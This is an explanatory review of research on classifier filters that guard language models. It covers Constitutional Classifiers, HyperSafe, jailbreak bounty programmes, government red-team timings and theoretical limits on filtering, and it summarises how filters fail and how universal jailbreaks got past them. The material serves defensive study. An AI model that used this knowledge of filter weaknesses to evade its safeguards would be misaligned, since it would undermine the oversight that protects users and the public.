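The new answers may be easier to catch. Karne tested seven filters that read either requests or the model's activity as it reads them, and set each to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Every filter caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The model and the filters seem to rely on some of the same cues in the wording, so they tend to miss the same requests. Combining two filters helped little for the same reason.

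A filter that catches 90% of all harmful requests may therefore catch a much smaller share of the ones a well-trained model answers. Fine-tuning often makes a model answer blunt requests that it used to refuse, and filters recognise blunt requests well. The filter's average miss rate on answered requests could then fall even as more harmful answers got through. Karne did not test this on fine-tuned models, and none of those filters read the model's answers.

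*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an output filter that read both the request and the answer. In this study, web search access, not fine-tuning, raised the rate of harmful outputs. The figures are averages for eight models.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate without the filter | 24.6% | 46.4% |
| Harmful-output rate with the filter | 3.6% | 5.1% |
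| False alarms | 7–9% | 21–25% |

The model's rate of harmful outputs nearly doubled, but the rate after filtering rose by only about 40%, because the filter's miss rate fell from 15% to 11%. However, the filter also wrongly flagged roughly three times as many harmless answers.

Fine-tuning can also make answers harder for filters to classify. Llama Guard made mistakes on the single-letter replies of models trained on ARC, which shows that a filter can fail when answers look unlike its training data. Most of those mistakes were false alarms, but an unfamiliar format could also cause a filter to miss harmful answers.

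Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, tried to solve this by fitting a filter to each fine-tuned model. A small side network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main model, reads the main model's internal activity and decides whether the user's prompt is harmful. If it is, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. Training a new side network for every model would be slow, so a separate network generates its weights in three steps:

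1. Run 50 prompts from the new task through the fine-tuned model.
2. Average the model's internal activity in each layer.
3. Feed those averages to the generating network, which produces the side network's weights in one pass.

Aliev and colleagues trained this system on models fine-tuned for 18 tasks and tested it on models fine-tuned for other tasks, 12 in all. They used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Before fine-tuning, harmful-output rates on three test sets were all below 5%. Afterwards, the averages were between 19% and 31%. With HyperSafe, no fine-tuned model exceeded 0.7% on any test set. The table gives the averages for Llama-3-8B and Aliev and colleagues' figures for Llama Guard 4.

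| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| After fine-tuning, with HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53.6% | 6.5% | 6.7% |

HyperSafe trained on about 7,000 prompts from BeaverTails, so AdvBench and HEx-PHI give a fairer comparison, even though the BeaverTails test used different prompts. Llama Guard 4 still looks much worse on those two, but Aliev and colleagues describe its figures as the share of harmful prompts that it missed. The figures cannot be rates of harmful output, because one of them, 53.6%, is higher than the rate for any fine-tuned model without a filter, and a filter can only remove answers.

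A missed prompt causes harm only if the model answers it harmfully. If Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of AdvBench prompts at random, and the fine-tuned models answered 23.3% of those harmfully, about 1.5% of all the prompts would get a harmful answer. The true figure could be higher, since Karne's results suggest that filters and models tend to fail on the same requests. HyperSafe would probably still perform better, but by much less than the table implies.

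HyperSafe and Llama Guard 4 both classified prompts in this comparison, so it does not show how many of the fine-tuned models' harmful answers Llama Guard 4 would have caught by reading them. Aliev and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for Llama Guard 4. They measured how HyperSafe affected the models' accuracy on their tasks, which fell by less than a point on average. On two of the 12 tasks, sorting news stories and following Dolly's instructions, Llama-3-8B lost about 3.5 points, perhaps because HyperSafe blocked some harmless prompts. They did not test harmless prompts that look harmful, which cause most of filters' false alarms.

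## Do output filters hold up under attack?

Output filters make harmful answers much harder to get, but researchers and attackers have found ways past even the strongest ones. Experts now need hours to defeat the best-defended systems, while some earlier ones took minutes. Most of this evidence concerns chemical, biological and similar weapons. Filters for violent, sexual or hateful text have had far less testing against attacks.

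### Choosing the least harmful answer

An early experiment compared safety training with a simple check on the model's output. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 American crowdworkers to make Anthropic's chat models behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They did not know which of four versions they were talking to:

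- The plain model had seen one example conversation, so that it would act as an assistant.
- The prompted model had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- The sampling model wrote 16 answers, and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful to show.
- The trained model had learned, through reinforcement learning, to write answers that the same scoring model rated highly.

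The sampling model resisted attack best overall, though at the largest size the trained model's answers scored as well for harmlessness. The prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain one.

Ganguli and colleagues thought the sampling model did well partly because it tended to give evasive answers. They did not measure this, so nobody knows how much of its resistance came from unhelpful replies. The harmlessness scores also favour the sampling model, because the same scoring model that chose its answers also graded them. The workers' ratings avoid that problem, but they are subjective. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attempts again, they agreed only modestly on which had succeeded, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.55.

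### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published case for filters comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an input filter and an output filter that block text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the filters mostly on text that other models had written:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
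2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind.
3. They translated and reworded these examples, and added versions in the style of known attacks.
4. A model wrote further attacks.
5. They added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms, and fine-tuned language models to tell the two kinds apart.

After each token, the output filter estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A later, lower estimate cannot restart an answer that the filter has stopped, so the highest estimate so far is what matters. The researchers built this into the training by using the prediction

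p = (1 − ω) × s + ω × m

where s is the current estimate, m is the highest so far, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. Starting with the current estimate lets the filter learn from every token, which makes early training more stable.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for a real product.

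Sharma and colleagues then took a sample of the testers' prompts and measured how much each safeguard contributed.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the model's training and the input filter. This does not show how well the output filter would have worked alone. The rate was only 16% even without safeguards, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters.

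A second version had smaller filters, more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that these filters cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds partly by how well the filters caught their own set of attacks, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low. With the filters, the system refused about 19 more ordinary conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance. False alarms rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

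In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with filters against chemical weapons content. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although a company would normally investigate repeated attacks and fix weaknesses. Still, the fact that anyone succeeded matters more than how few did, because one person can share a working method with many others.

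### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's first output filter checked answers without the requests that prompted them, so it could miss answers that looked harmless out of context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output filters with one that reads both sides of the conversation. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they developed versions that need less.

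In the final version, a linear probe that used little compute monitored the main model's internal activity throughout every conversation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

Testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. A serious failure meant that a single attack method got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

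| System | Filter cost, compared with older design | Attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One filter, reads both sides | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses about 1% as much compute as the main model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters.

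The gain in security is less certain because serious failures were rare. At the older design's failure rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, although different people attacked the systems, which protected different models.

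The final system refused 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but it is only about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design in the table refused. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the system blocked, so the share of harmless conversations refused may be lower.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Testers in the paid programme also found none for the version with a small and a large filter, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in one testing programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

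Even successful attacks can leave the attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attack methods on harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack companies' models. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one model to give answers about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, this took more than 7 hours and a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

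The institute found much less progress outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's testing team, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies may build extra filters for only one kind of harm, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without many false alarms. The longest times are therefore a poor guide to how well filters stop hateful or sexual text.

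Later tests show the same unevenness. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

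More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them.

These tests cover whole systems, including safety training, filters and monitoring, so they do not show how much of the delay comes from output filters. Automation may shorten the delay. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

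### Does harm level off above zero?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that filters with limited computing power will always let some harm through. They tested models on prompts about cybersecurity and on unsafe prompts from a public data set. Their simplest filter had a model write several answers and chose the one that looked least risky, based mainly on keywords. A second also considered features such as length, and a third used some of the answers to set a risk threshold before accepting one.

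Each filter could query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt. The table shows the share of final answers labelled harmful with the simplest filter.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The improvement slowed after 16 queries, but all three rates were still falling at 64. For the largest model, the rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries. The results therefore do not establish a lower limit on harm.

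The filters' simplicity could also explain much of the remaining harm. Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully 90% of the time, independently on each try. The chance that all 64 answers are harmful is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so a filter that reliably detected harm would almost always find a safe answer. If harmful answers remain after 64 tries, either the filter often fails to detect harm or the model almost never answers some prompts safely. In the second case, a filter could prevent harm by returning a standard refusal, but the filters in this experiment could only select from the model's answers.

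Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, so a harmless explanation that contained technical terms and numbered steps could count as harmful. Such mistakes could keep the measured rate above zero even if no harmful answers remained. A more elaborate filter, which also checked refusals and had the model criticise its answers, did not bring the rate to zero either. The experiment is good evidence that simple filters are inadequate, but it provides little evidence about trained filters like Anthropic's.

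### What the theory rules out

Dutt and colleagues also support their claim with theory, starting from the observation that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If P is the original model and P′ is the trained one, they assume that

if P(y | x) > 0, then P′(y | x) > 0

for every prompt x and answer y. This is realistic for most training methods, but it says nothing about how small the probability can become. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a trillion trillion still counts as possible.

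They then argue that no filter with a limited number of queries can remove all the remaining harm. This can be true only of filters that must keep useful answers, because a filter that replaced every answer with a fixed refusal would leave no harm. One of their results gives a minimum level of harm roughly proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of what counts as harmful and m is the number of queries. This minimum roughly halves when the number of queries doubles, so it does not predict that harm will level off as filters get more queries.

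In the theoretical paper *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) treat a filter as a program that must decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning. They assume that a model can follow arbitrary instructions, including ones that work like computer programs. They conclude that the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. They add that answers which are each acceptable may together provide forbidden knowledge. A filter could still be right nearly all the time, or block whatever it cannot classify, though this would cause more false alarms.

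According to Dutt and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to construct cases in which no efficient outside filter can tell harmful texts from harmless ones, although a more powerful model with hidden information can.

Dutt and colleagues sketch a similar proof, which assumes that there are one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a secret key, and a filter without the key can do no better than chance.

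These results show that no efficient outside filter can be perfect for every possible model, but not how often real users and models produce texts that a filter cannot classify. The filter in Dutt and colleagues' proof has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's probe uses the model's internal activity, so the proof does not directly cover it, although that does not make the probe secure.

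### What can a formal guarantee cover?

Testing can show only that a filter withstood the attacks people tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a stronger claim about three toxic-text filters they built from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each filter turns a text into a list of numbers x and then calculates a score,

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

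where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 known toxic texts and drew a box around them by finding the lowest and highest value of each number. (They first rotated the data to make the box fit more tightly.) The lowest score in the box is easy to calculate. Wherever a weight is positive, take the lowest value of that number, and wherever it is negative, take the highest. If even this score is above the filter's threshold, the filter must flag everything in the box.

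Suppose a filter multiplies two numbers by weights of 2 and −1, with b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. This gives a score of 0.73, so the proof succeeds. If the first number can fall to 0, the lowest total is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails.

The proof failed for all three filters, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes. A box can fail because of an empty corner that no real text would reach. But a box also always fails if it contains even one toxic text that the filter misses, and the filters gave some of the known toxic texts scores of 0.07 or less, far below their thresholds.

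Kezins and colleagues then tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold. The table compares this figure with the results of an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts.

| Filter | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Probability above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
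| BERT | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 80% |

GPT-2 made the most mistakes in the ordinary test but had the best guarantee, so the guarantee is a poor way to compare filters. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's guarantee to 100%, but the filter then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

Even a successful proof would cover only the last step of the calculation. It would guarantee that the filter flags any text whose numbers fall inside the box, but not that a new toxic text's numbers will. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of toxic texts that the researchers had not used to draw it. The results also don't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as encouragement to self-harm.

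### Filters and downloaded weights

An output filter protects only where somebody runs it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the filter, because the filter is a separate program.

The UK AI Security Institute adds that developers cannot fix weaknesses in copies of a model that other people already have, and that basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals. Davies describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

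A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can still use a filter to protect its customers, because the customers do not control those servers. If a business instead fine-tunes a provider's model through an API, the provider can keep filtering the answers.

Keeping harmful knowledge out of the model would protect even downloaded copies. The institute reports early evidence that developers can do this by removing certain data before training while preserving useful abilities. It is not yet clear how precisely or how well this works.

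### Slowing attackers down

To prevent harm reliably, a filter must withstand every attacker, including those with time, money and automated tools. No published test shows that any filter does this, and Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. A filter that makes harm harder and slower can still be worthwhile. Many people who want a forbidden answer will give up long before spending seven hours on it, and the delay gives the provider time to notice repeated attempts, suspend the account or fix the weakness.

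The delay matters more when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step project in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all the detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes much of this protection because one method works for most of the steps, so they are no longer independent.

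The institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. But the delay is limited if open-weight models soon gain the same ability. In December 2025, the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

Defenders of filters also argue that each one only has to catch some of what the other safeguards miss. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the second filter misses half the attacks that the first one misses, 5% get past both. A second filter still helps, but how much depends on how different the two filters' weaknesses are.

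Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate filters on about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a filter's scores than two filters' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, when both combinations were set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The probe probably helps because it uses the main model's internal activity, which the separate filters cannot see. However, these were old attacks, and a new attacker could look for a method that defeats both the probe and the filter.
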